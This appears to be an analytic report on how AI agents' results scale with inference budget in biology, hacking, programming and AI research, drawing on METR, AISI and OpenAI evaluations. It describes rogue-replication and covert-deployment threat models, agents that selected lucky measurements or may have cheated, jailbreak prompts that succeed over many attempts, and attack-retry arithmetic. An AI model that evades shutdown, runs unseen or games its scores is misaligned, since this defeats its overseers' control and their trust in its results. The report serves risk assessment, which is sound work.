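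Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse at its top reasoning setting than at its lowest, but it also used fewer tokens there. Gemini 4 Argon also used fewer tokens at its top setting, yet its score rose. Most of the tokens in these runs were input that the model had already read on earlier turns, and Argon wrote about twice as much at the top setting but read less. The reasoning setting is therefore an unreliable measure of budget, and a rule based on total tokens could classify the more capable setting as the smaller budget.

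The remaining 15 tasks required the agent to decide which DNA molecules an experiment needed. Five of the eight models scored lower at the top setting than at the middle one. With so few tasks, this may be chance, but some failures do not seem to come from too little effort. On one task, the models submitted 39 designs at their top settings, and 38 of them contained four correctly built molecules. None included the fifth, a control needed to rule out another explanation.

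Repeated attempts helped much more than higher settings. GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 27% with one attempt to 60% with five and 72% with ten, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. If all the tasks had been equally difficult, the pass@k formula would have given 96% for ten attempts, but the model never solved 14 of the 50.

For the same money, several cheap attempts could also be more effective than one expensive attempt. Ten attempts by GPT-6.1 Sol cost about $4.60 and produced at least one working plan for 66% of the tasks. A single attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 at its top setting cost $4.69 and succeeded 19% of the time.

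This comparison relies on the simulator to identify the working plan. Sivakumar and colleagues observed that a failed plan usually looks complete and well reasoned, and only someone who already knows what the experiment requires can see the mistake.

### Prediction and design on a computer

In some biological work, an agent gets a score it can use to improve its next attempt. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 build prediction programs for nine problems from published studies in the physical and life sciences. The agent could test each program on data it had set aside. The researchers scored the programs on a scale where 0 matches a trivial guess and 1 matches the published deep learning method.

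| Budget | Average score |
|---|---|
| One attempt, 30-minute limit | 0.88 |
| One attempt, 150-minute limit | 0.88 |
| Best of five 30-minute attempts | 0.90 |
| Ten rounds of revision | 0.92 |
| Five hours of revision | 0.96 |

A longer time limit alone made no difference. Repeated testing and revision may have helped, but the evidence is weak because none of the gains was statistically significant. The agents that had longer limits or revised their work could also read documentation that often stated the published result, and in two of the five-hour runs the agent used these published results to estimate its own score.

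OpenAI uses prediction tasks of this kind to judge whether a model could help an expert create a new and highly dangerous threat, which is its "Critical" level for biology. In one task, the model receives laboratory measurements for about half of a set of changes to a well-studied human protein and predicts the effects of the rest. A perfect score is 1, and OpenAI's provisional threshold is 0.60. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40 at best, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.30. Astra also stayed below the threshold on the three other current tests for this level. OpenAI gives a single result per model version for these tests too, so the results do not show whether more computation would raise the scores to the threshold.

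SecureBio's tests of Astra suggest that agents are improving faster at computational work than at answering questions. Astra scored slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol on one knowledge test (65.9% against 66.5%) and further below on another (61.6% against 67.6%). But when SecureBio asked agents to rebuild biological AI models from published papers, a version of Astra trained without refusals reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol. Astra was also the first model SecureBio had seen produce usable protein designs within the time and computation allowed. That result depends on the budget, since a weaker model might have done the same with a higher limit.

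A computer score is useful only if it tracks laboratory results. OpenAI has retired a test in which models designed DNA sequences and another program predicted how strongly proteins would bind to them. OpenAI expected it to become harder over time to tell real progress from designs that exploited the program's errors. A large budget could make this worse, because an agent can try more designs and keep the ones the program overrates.

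### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 153 participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI models without the usual safety filters. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus, and had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025.

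Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with AI also tended to get further through each task. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

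So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the observed rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Participants in the trial used anywhere from almost no tokens to 1.4 million over the eight weeks. In the AI group, people who used more tokens per session were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells. The estimated odds ratio was 1.39, and its 95% interval of 0.71 to 2.73 is compatible with a substantial benefit or some harm. Hong and colleagues randomised access to AI, not the amount of use, so heavy users may have been the people who were struggling most.

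Even the heaviest user in the trial used few tokens compared with AI agents. At its top setting, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged more than twice that user's total per attempt at one cloning plan, and AISI allows 50 million tokens for one hacking exercise. The comparison is rough because agents' totals count repeated text, but the trial did not test large inference budgets.

The participants were limited mostly by their own time and skill. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and for each one they had to know what to ask, judge the answer, find the right materials and carry out the work by hand. Four in ten never uploaded an image for a model to examine. When they asked about assembling DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences or materials, and a novice may not notice such errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows hand technique better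 than text does.

A larger budget could improve the answers without removing these limits. Newer models may also help more than those of mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

Trials on a computer don't require manual skill. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited ten people without a scientific background for written tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and 47 with programming experience for coding and agent tasks. The results still depend on the novice as well as the model, because the novice decides what to ask and which answers to accept.

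### Why slow experiments change the curve

A hacking agent often gets feedback within seconds on whether a command worked. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants who submitted assembled DNA received sequencing results within 24 hours. GPT-6 Astra could write about 180 cloning plans in that time for about $380, at its median of 7.9 minutes per attempt. A simulator could check all of them, but a laboratory would have completed only one round of sequencing.

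This suggests that performance on laboratory work will often level off sooner than performance on hacking as the budget grows. Extra reasoning can remove calculation errors and contradictions before anyone starts an experiment. After that, more tokens mostly produce more plans, and text alone rarely shows which of them would work. Contamination, poor handling or an unreliable batch of material can also ruin a well-planned experiment. The next substantial improvement may require a result from the laboratory.

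Slow experiments also make extra computation more worthwhile up to that point. If each cloning plan has the same independent chance of success, p, and a laboratory tries new plans until one works, the expected number of tries is 1/p. That is about 6.0 at GPT-6 Astra's lowest setting (p = 0.168) and about 3.7 at its top setting (p = 0.27), so spending another $1.51 per plan would save more than two experiments on average. Real savings would be smaller for easy tasks, and there would be none for tasks the model cannot solve.

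Biology differs least from hacking when software can check the results. An agent that designs molecules against an accurate scoring program can test thousands of candidates without waiting for a laboratory, so its results could keep improving with budget for much longer, up to the limit set by the program's accuracy.

Automated laboratories are another exception, and Laurent and colleagues count AI-driven ones among the current uses of AI in science. An agent connected to one can order an experiment, read the measurements and revise its plan without a skilled person at the bench. The experiments give it real feedback, but slowly. If each round takes a day, a month allows about 30 rounds, however many tokens the agent uses. Testing 100 samples per round instead of one would give 3,000 results rather than 30, perhaps with few extra tokens. Progress would then depend more on the laboratory's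 capacity than on the inference budget.

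## Do autonomous work and AI research by AI improve with larger agent budgets?

Recent agents can rebuild large programs if they have enough tokens and a set of tests to check their work against. Agents also do better on AI research problems with larger budgets, but in evaluations up to mid-2026 people made better use of large budgets. There is much less evidence about self-replication, or about work that depends on judgement.

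### Two dangers and the tests that stand in for them

METR assesses new models against two developments it considers likely steps towards AI systems taking control from people. The first is AI R&D automation, in which AI makes AI researchers more than ten times faster or otherwise sets off very rapid progress. The second is rogue replication, in which an AI system acquires and keeps the resources it needs to run independently of people, and evades shutdown.

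Autonomous work and AI research by AI have both come closer to being hazardous during 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents that AI companies used internally plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for accelerated research, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is a plausible cause.

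METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the speed-up at about that level, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a securities filing that week, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's report as showing that the company had already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed in current ones.

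Testers cannot safely reproduce either danger, so they use long programming tasks as substitutes for unsupervised work in general and machine-learning problems as substitutes for AI research. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, METR expected that models over the next six months would still fail at least half of the programming tasks that take an expert more than 20 hours. From this it judged such models very unlikely to replicate, because an agent hiding from police and fraud investigators would have to carry out much more complex operations reliably.

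This argument does not directly measure how budget affects replication. Cost would matter, though, because an agent running independently would have to earn or steal enough money to pay for its own computation.

### METR's time horizons in November 2026

METR summarises performance on programming tasks as a time horizon. Its method, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is to have an agent attempt each task six times and then fit a curve that relates success to the time a skilled person needs. If t is the human time and h is the 50% horizon, the curve can be written as

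chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. These figures give a b of about 0.8, and the formula then predicts that the model would succeed on about 29% of attempts at eight-hour tasks.

A horizon is an average over very different tasks. METR found that, among tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would help mainly on the tasks with mixed results.

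By May 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models, and METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with a new suite that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

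Models did worse on tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that training models by reward is easiest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. A good choice of research direction is harder to reward because its value may take months to become clear.

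The same weakness could limit the gains from a larger budget, because an agent that cannot tell a useful evaluation from a useless one has little to guide its second draft. This is an inference from the results in other fields, since the 3.6-month trend compares successive models and does not show how one model's results change with its budget.

### Where extra tokens stopped helping

AISI found that models kept gaining from larger budgets on hacking tasks, but cautioned in March 2026 that METR's results suggested this might not hold for all software engineering. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it allowed the model 32 million tokens per attempt, more than in any of its earlier evaluations. The model generally used the tokens productively, but the effect was modest beyond 5 million. METR concluded that the models it compared were unlikely to benefit from higher limits.

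A related model, GPT-5.1 Codex, was still making progress at 100 million tokens on AISI's simulated company network. The difference may come from task length. The network attack takes an expert 14 to 20 hours, while many of METR's tasks take minutes or a few hours. Once a budget is large enough for every task a model can do, raising it adds little. The plateau may therefore have reflected METR's mix of tasks as well as the model's limits.

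Token counts are also hard to compare between tests. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used more tokens per action than some earlier models because OpenAI's API lacked an option that METR's scaffold normally used, so METR raised the token limit to compensate. Some models' scores jumped near the end of the budget because the scaffold prompted them with a reminder to submit their work, not because of additional reasoning.

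Changing the scaffold made a larger difference than the last 27 million tokens. With OpenAI's Codex scaffold, the estimated 50% horizon fell below an hour, although METR could not run the two scaffolds on exactly the same tasks.

Combining different agents also made a large difference. METR calculated that an imaginary agent matching the best-performing agent on each task would have a horizon of about 10 hours, nearly four times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR warns that this figure is much too high for any real agent, because the calculation uses the luckiest results, chosen afterwards, and may include runs in which agents cheated. The result does suggest that agents were failing at different tasks, and that a longer run by one of them might not have fixed its failures.

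Larger models may use large budgets better. Ruiloba Portilla found that larger models gained more per token on harder and longer tasks, while smaller models benefited more on easier ones. He found no consistent change in gain per token over time.

### Rebuilding programs with a billion tokens

The published test of autonomous work with the largest budgets is *MirrorCode*, developed by the research institute Epoch AI with METR. An agent must write a new version of an existing program without seeing the original code or using the internet. The new version must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests that the agent never sees. The 25 programs include data tools, interpreters and bioinformatics software.

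In the main experiment, agents could use up to 1 billion tokens per attempt on all but the largest programs. That is ten times AISI's limit for its simulated network attacks, though the work here was ordinary.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week and $150 an hour, that work would cost $12,000 to $102,000, so the agent cost about 0.2% to 2% as much.

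Another run lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. Under Redwood Research's distinction, much of this spending reflects the size of the task rather than extra effort to raise the chance of success.

Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 56%, but The Decoder reports that every model failed on the most complex programs. According to Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, the leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs.

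MirrorCode shows that a model can use a very large budget productively, but it provides less evidence about how much the model's success depends on the last few hundred million tokens. AISI cites a recent model that used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress that previous models could not. Both the model and the amount of computation changed, so this progress can't be attributed to the larger budget alone.

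The public leaderboard now allows 10 billion tokens per attempt. Its scores can't be added to the same curve because it leaves out the smallest programs and uses a different set of programming languages. It also stops each attempt after seven days, which would have cut off the 19-day run even if tokens remained.

The original programs are open source, so models have probably seen some of the code in training. Epoch AI's checks found no sign that models had memorized several of the programs they rebuilt, and found signs of memorization for some programs they failed to rebuild. Epoch AI concludes that memorization may have contributed to the results but did not dominate them.

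MirrorCode's design also favours long runs, because the agent knows exactly what the finished program should do and can test each part as it goes. A researcher, by contrast, often has to decide what is worth building.

### More attempts at AI research

METR's RE-Bench, published in 2024, was an early comparison of people and agents on machine-learning research at different time budgets. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts. People scored slightly higher than the agents with eight hours, and twice as high with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts. The agents found some improvements quickly, but people gained more from additional time.

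The agents' scores nevertheless kept rising as METR gave them more attempts. Joel Becker, a METR researcher, recalls in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that he and his colleagues expected the curve of scores against attempts to flatten, because the models of the time seemed far too weak for such problems, but it stayed straight as they collected more data. Scores within a single long run did typically level off.

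Repeated attempts were especially useful on RE-Bench because agents could usually see their score as they worked. A simple scaffold could therefore run one attempt after another and keep the highest-scoring result without a human judge.

METR (2026) has since measured spending on a problem that people had already optimised heavily. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors compete to train a small language model to a set standard in the shortest time. The work resembles part of what AI companies do, and the Muon optimiser, a training method invented for the speedrun, is now widely used. But the models are far smaller than commercial ones, and a training run takes less than two minutes.

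Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. METR then ran six agents, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026, and plotted their improvement against their total spending.

The expenditure horizon is the amount of spending at which the human and agent curves cross. Agents achieve more than people for the same money below that amount, and less above it. METR estimated expenditure horizons of between zero and $3,000, after more than $10,000 of spending. At METR's rate for human work, $3,000 buys an improvement of about 1.2%, or one second of training time.

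GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to do better with larger budgets, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their final programs, because the agents had selected lucky measurements. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though METR thought that only about 70% of their contributions met the standards of the project's maintainer. A curve that records the best score so far can therefore rise with budget even when the agent has achieved nothing.

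Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. An agent that spends $10,000 this way uses only $1,000 to $3,000 on its own reasoning and actions, and the rest on training models. A token limit would not restrict most of that spending. METR thinks its set-up was wasteful, because the agents had continuous access to four servers of H100 chips, but doubts that a cheaper one would have raised the largest improvement.

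Even if an agent outperforms a person with $1,000, ten such agents may not outperform a person with $10,000. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. The first run finds most of those within reach, leaving fewer for the next. A second hacking attempt is valuable if it succeeds where the first failed, but a second optimisation run has to find an improvement that the first did not.

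These results apply to agents working alone. METR expects that people working with agents could do better than people or agents alone, and it gives the NanoGPT figures as a preliminary demonstration on one problem.

### Other research tests with different budgets

Induction Labs' FrontierML benchmark gave models different allowances of computation and data. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher with larger allowances. These allowances cover the resources for doing research, so the gains don't show the effect of longer reasoning alone.

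A separate benchmark with the same name, from Synthetic Sciences, gives agents 12 hours and access to H100 chips for 25 research challenges. All five models tested fell below the benchmark's target, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026).

AutoResearchExam, from the company Bespoke Labs, follows agents through 24 hours of work on 29 machine-learning problems. Agents try to raise a score they can see, but the benchmark grades them on hidden data, which guards against the kind of false progress that METR found in the speedrun. The agents' ranking changes with how long they have worked, so an agent that leads early may not be the best choice for a longer project.

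Scoring higher on such problems also falls short of automating research as a whole. Owen (2026) concludes in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that models have not reached that point, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

### The dispute over the cost of long tasks

If agents become too expensive on long tasks, large budgets will matter less in practice than the curves suggest. Toby Ord used METR's data on spending and time horizons to estimate the cost per hour of human work replaced, dividing the cost of a run by the length of task it could complete. For a typical model, this hourly cost falls at first, reaches a low that he calls the sweet spot, and then rises steeply near the longest tasks the model can manage.

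If the horizon grows as the nth power of spending, doubling the horizon multiplies spending by 2^(1/n) and the hourly cost by half that factor.

| Value of n | Spending needed to double the horizon | Change in hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.15 times as much | Falls by 43% |
| 1 | Twice as much | None |
| 1/3 | 8 times as much | Rises fourfold |

The sweet spot is where n falls below 1. On AISI's hacking tasks, doubling the frontier horizon took about 2.9 times the tokens, so tokens per hour of human work rose by about 45% with each doubling.

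Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected to how these curves were derived from METR's data. METR gave the agents one large budget and calculated what they would have scored if stopped earlier, instead of asking them to do their best with $1, then with $10. An agent that leaves an essential part of the work until late, as GPT-5 sometimes did, therefore appears to achieve nothing with a small budget. It might have taken a quicker route and succeeded if it had been told in advance that it had only $1.

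Ord accepted that the curves do not show the best possible result at each cost, and described the trend he found in the limited data as noisy. Greenblatt guesses that better-designed runs would come closer to the pattern Redwood Research proposed.

His objection mainly affects the small-budget end of the curve, where stopping runs early distorts the results most. Near the full budget, few runs are cut short, so the steep rise in hourly cost needs another explanation, such as agents pursuing approaches that will never work. The objection also applies to AISI's capability curves, which come from scoring long runs at points before they end. These curves may understate what a model could do with a small budget, and so overstate how much it gains from a large one.

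Becker argues that many benchmarks understate what models can do because they stop the models too soon. He considers a budget adequate if it lasts until performance levels off or, for anyone concerned with cost, until the agent has spent more than a person would.

On WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems, agents spend at most a few dollars on tasks that might take a person hours and cost hundreds of dollars. On PaperBench, where the task is to replicate 20 research papers, people scored about twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. The performance of 2025 agents levelled off after a few hours, but Becker expects that agents from April 2026 could make use of much more time.

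Not all of Becker's examples show that a larger limit would help. On PostTrainBench, agents have ten hours to improve a language model, but some stop after two to four. Longer runs tend to score higher, which could mean that more work produces better results, or that stronger agents work for longer. Raising the limit would not change what an agent does if it already stops early. It might need different instructions, or a scaffold that makes it continue. Becker acknowledges that METR does not yet know which kinds of task benefit from more tokens.

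Ord and Becker can both be right, because hourly costs can rise steeply and still be low. The low estimate of an engineer's price was almost 50 times the cost of the gotree run. On the NanoGPT speedrun, people were a better use of money than agents by the time the budget reached $3,000. How much an agent can achieve for a given sum therefore depends heavily on the task, even within programming.

### What OpenAI's research figures measure

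OpenAI published results from its researchers' everyday work in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). It estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

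These numbers do not measure how results change with an agent's budget. The rise from 23% to 46% took place between two dates, and in that time OpenAI's models improved and its researchers may have changed what they asked agents to do. The $2,400 is one person's spending in a day, possibly on dozens of tasks, and could include many failed runs or a single very long one.

The figures are more useful as a check on the benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared OpenAI's results with time horizons estimated from general capability scores and METR's data. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as a similar figure from Google.

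Part of that gap comes from the estimates, which extrapolate from one measure to another, but the work also differs. METR's standard tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human completion times come from people new to the project. An established researcher already knows the code and its history, so a task that takes that person two hours might take a newcomer much longer. Since publishing *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR has also found that agents do much worse when the work is less structured.

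## How much do test curves say about real harm?

A test curve describes real misuse only if the attacker, like the tester, can tell when an attempt has worked and try again after a failure. Someone looking for flaws in a private copy of a program can do both, but someone attacking a guarded network or following a laboratory plan often cannot. In those cases, a test curve may exaggerate what a larger budget would achieve. Test curves can also understate it, because testers use simple scaffolds and stop runs early.

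### Wrong answers that pass the check

Pass@k assumes that a perfect checker picks out the successful attempt. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed how much depends on this assumption. Suppose that each attempt is right with probability p, and that the checker accepts every right answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability f. If the user keeps trying until the checker accepts something, the chance that the accepted answer is right is

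p / (p + (1 − p)f).

The formula does not include the number of attempts. More attempts make the checker more likely to accept an answer, but they do not make the accepted answer more reliable.

Suppose 1% of attempts are right (p = 0.01), and the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05). Out of 10,000 attempts, about 100 are right and 9,900 are wrong. The checker accepts the 100 right answers and about 495 wrong ones, so only about 17% of accepted answers are right.

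Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a limited number of attempts. With N attempts, the chance of ending up with a right answer is the result above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s = p + (1 − p)f is the chance that the checker accepts any one attempt. For the same illustration:

| Attempts | Perfect checker | Checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
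| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 63% | 17% |
| 1,000 | Over 99% | 17% |

At ten attempts the two checkers give similar results, so a test with a small budget could easily miss the problem.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on two sets of short programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed each benchmark's ordinary tests, then ran much more thorough tests to find out which of those programs worked. Weaker models more often produced wrong programs that passed the ordinary tests. Some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers added a penalty for each wrong program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for making more attempts.

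There are partial replies to this criticism. *T1* (2025) proves, for a simplified case, that a more accurate checker raises the chance of choosing a correct answer. It also proposes using software tools to filter out wrong answers. In the illustration, reducing f from 5% to 0.1% raises the share of accepted answers that are correct from 17% to 91%. McFadyen and colleagues report that in a small pilot, a model choosing among several answers recovered much of the gap on some benchmarks.

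Adding more checkers of the same kind may help less, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight AI judges. If two checks that each accept 5% of wrong answers were independent, they would together accept only 0.25%, and 80% of the answers that passed both would be right.

The criticism is therefore weaker for hacking than for biology. A working login or a program that crashes on command leaves little doubt that the attack worked, so f is close to zero and the measured curve needs little correction. In biology, a faulty laboratory plan can look complete, and a slow experiment may be the only dependable way to check it.

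### Retries against a defended target

The same formula can describe an attack on a system whose defenders may notice failures. Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and f is the chance that a failed attempt ends the attack, for example because the defenders block the attacker. With p = 0.05 and f = 0.10, the chance of eventual success is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 34%.

Without detection, 90 attempts would give a 99% chance of success. With detection, the chance is 27% after ten attempts and never exceeds 34%, however many attempts are made. These figures are illustrative because no one has measured a typical value of f for AI attacks on real networks.

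A larger budget helps most against such a target if it improves each attempt. If longer preparation raised p from 0.05 to 0.30, the chance of eventual success would rise to 81%. But a longer run inside the network could also leave more traces and raise f. Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that a model can get better at hacking without getting better at concealing its activity.

The 34% limit applies to one target. An attacker who would accept any of ten companies with equally good but independent defences has about a 98.5% chance of breaking into at least one. An attacker can also rehearse on a copy of the target's software, where failures alert no one. Detection therefore limits retries most when the attacker wants a particular network and cannot reproduce it. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, had no active defenders, so its results correspond to f = 0.

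### Attack and defence in the same match

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested attack and defence together in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for practising hacking. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other team's. Each team ran one attacking agent and one defending agent, both using Claude Sonnet 4.

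| Outcome | Share of 46 teams |
|---|---|
| Attacker gained initial access | 28.3% |
| Attacker captured the flag for an ordinary user account | 13.0% |
| Attacker captured the flag for full control | 2.2% |
| Defender patched at least one vulnerability | 54.3% |
| Defender patched and kept every service available | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and suffered no intrusion | 15.2% |

Defenders patched a vulnerability significantly more often than attackers gained access. This advantage disappeared when defenders also had to keep their services running, because they often broke something while patching, for instance by changing remote-login settings that were not vulnerable. Attackers then led by 4.3 points, but the difference was not significant (95% interval −13.6 to +22.3 points), so either side could still have a real advantage.

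The comparison was somewhat uneven. Defenders started with full administrative access to their machines, while attackers had only an address. People sometimes had to redirect the agents. Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software and would benefit if defenders adopted it.

The success rates in these matches depended heavily on the definition of success. The defenders' rate fell from 54% to 15% when success required what a real organisation needs, although the agents and their budgets had not changed. A stricter definition would lower the attackers' rate too, since most teams that gained access went no further, probably in part because the 15-minute limit was too short. All the matches had the same limit, so they do not show how results change with budget.

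### How reliable are time horizons?

Time horizons convert test scores into hours of human work, but the conversion is less exact than it looks. METR's method assumes that tasks become harder for AI by the same amount each time the human working time doubles. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 software tasks and 26 AI models, and estimated the relationship from the data instead.

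They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take 30. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length. An increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. If hacking tasks have a similar flat stretch, a budget increase that multiplies the horizon by seven could mean a large or small gain in ability, depending on the starting horizon.

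The new method predicted results on unseen tasks better than the older one did on all 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used. It mainly changes the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The two methods give nearly the same estimates for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

They also found that a model's runs on a given task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time. The figure would be about 60% if success depended only on how long the task takes humans and runs were independent. Repeating a failed task therefore helps less than the average success rate for tasks of that length would suggest.

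Several other weaknesses affect the longest horizons most:

- **Few long tasks.** METR's tasks extend to only about 30 hours of human work. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.
- **Estimated human times.** For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timing from people who completed them, and used an expert's value instead.
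- **Sensitivity to analysis.** When models solve nearly every task, small statistical choices matter more. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one mistake had reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models.
- **Dependent estimates.** METR (2026) explained in January that its formula has too few adjustable numbers to fit the top and bottom of the success curve separately. A model that improves on tasks it usually fails can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon.

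*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a way to estimate human working times for benchmarks without exact timings, including the hacking benchmark Cybench. It uses METR's tasks to relate human time to difficulty for AI, then infers times for other tasks from how difficult AI finds them. But it assumes the same steady relationship that Nguyen and Fithian found to fail between 2 and 30 minutes. Because it derives its estimates from AI success, they would also be a poor independent test of whether human time predicts AI success.

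### Safeguards and scoring

Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to measure what it can do. The resulting curve applies to people who have an unrestricted model or a way around the restrictions. An ordinary customer may get a refusal at any budget, as happened in most of GPT-5.6 Sol's first Cybench runs.

A larger budget can also weaken the safeguards. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, note that a prompt designed to bypass safeguards often fails on one attempt, but that its success rate can approach 100% over many attempts. The detection formula applies again if the provider watches for such attempts and closes the account, but an attacker running an open-weight model on their own computer has no account that can be closed.

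The scoring rules can make a model look more useful than it would be in practice. AISI credits a run for its best submission, which is reasonable when the attacker can see the result of an exploit, but generous when a person has to choose between several plausible plans without knowing which one works. However, McFadyen and colleagues found that counting only the first or last submission did not change their conclusions about when one long run beats several short ones.

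### Why tests can understate capability

McFadyen and colleagues designed their experiment to give a lower bound, so they did not adapt the scaffold to each benchmark. They also limited reasoning to 16,000 tokens per model call, even when a whole run could use millions. A flat curve under these conditions may show only that this method had stopped helping.

They estimated the effect of dividing a budget from existing long runs, without running new experiments. They worked out what shorter runs would have achieved and combined the results. An attacker could instead start many short runs, continue the most promising ones, and pass information between them. In RAND's hacking tests, one model saved time and money by building on another's progress.

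Using several models could also help, but only if they succeed on different tasks. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on the same mathematics problems, so the second model would often fail where the first did. METR's programming results suggested that different agents failed at different tasks, so mixing agents may help more there.

Low spending limits probably hide more of what newer models can do than of what older ones can. METR sees some reason to believe that new models typically improve most on earlier ones at high spending, where they can reach scores that were almost impossible before at any price. Noam Brown, an AI researcher who has worked on inference scaling, argued in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* at a 2026 conference that single scores hide trends relevant to safety. He called for developers' safety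 frameworks to account for realistic use of large budgets.

The low end of the curve also matters. McFadyen and colleagues point out that large-budget results indicate what well-resourced attackers could do, while small-budget results indicate how many other people could do the same. An improvement at $10 per task may therefore increase the risk more than an equal improvement at $10,000, even if the highest score stays the same.

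### Forecasting many attempts from a few

Direct measurement becomes expensive at large inference budgets. At AISI's average of about $10 per run, five runs on each of 71 hacking tasks cost about $3,550 per model. Ten times the inference budget could raise that to $35,500. Reliable forecasts from cheap runs would avoid much of this expense.

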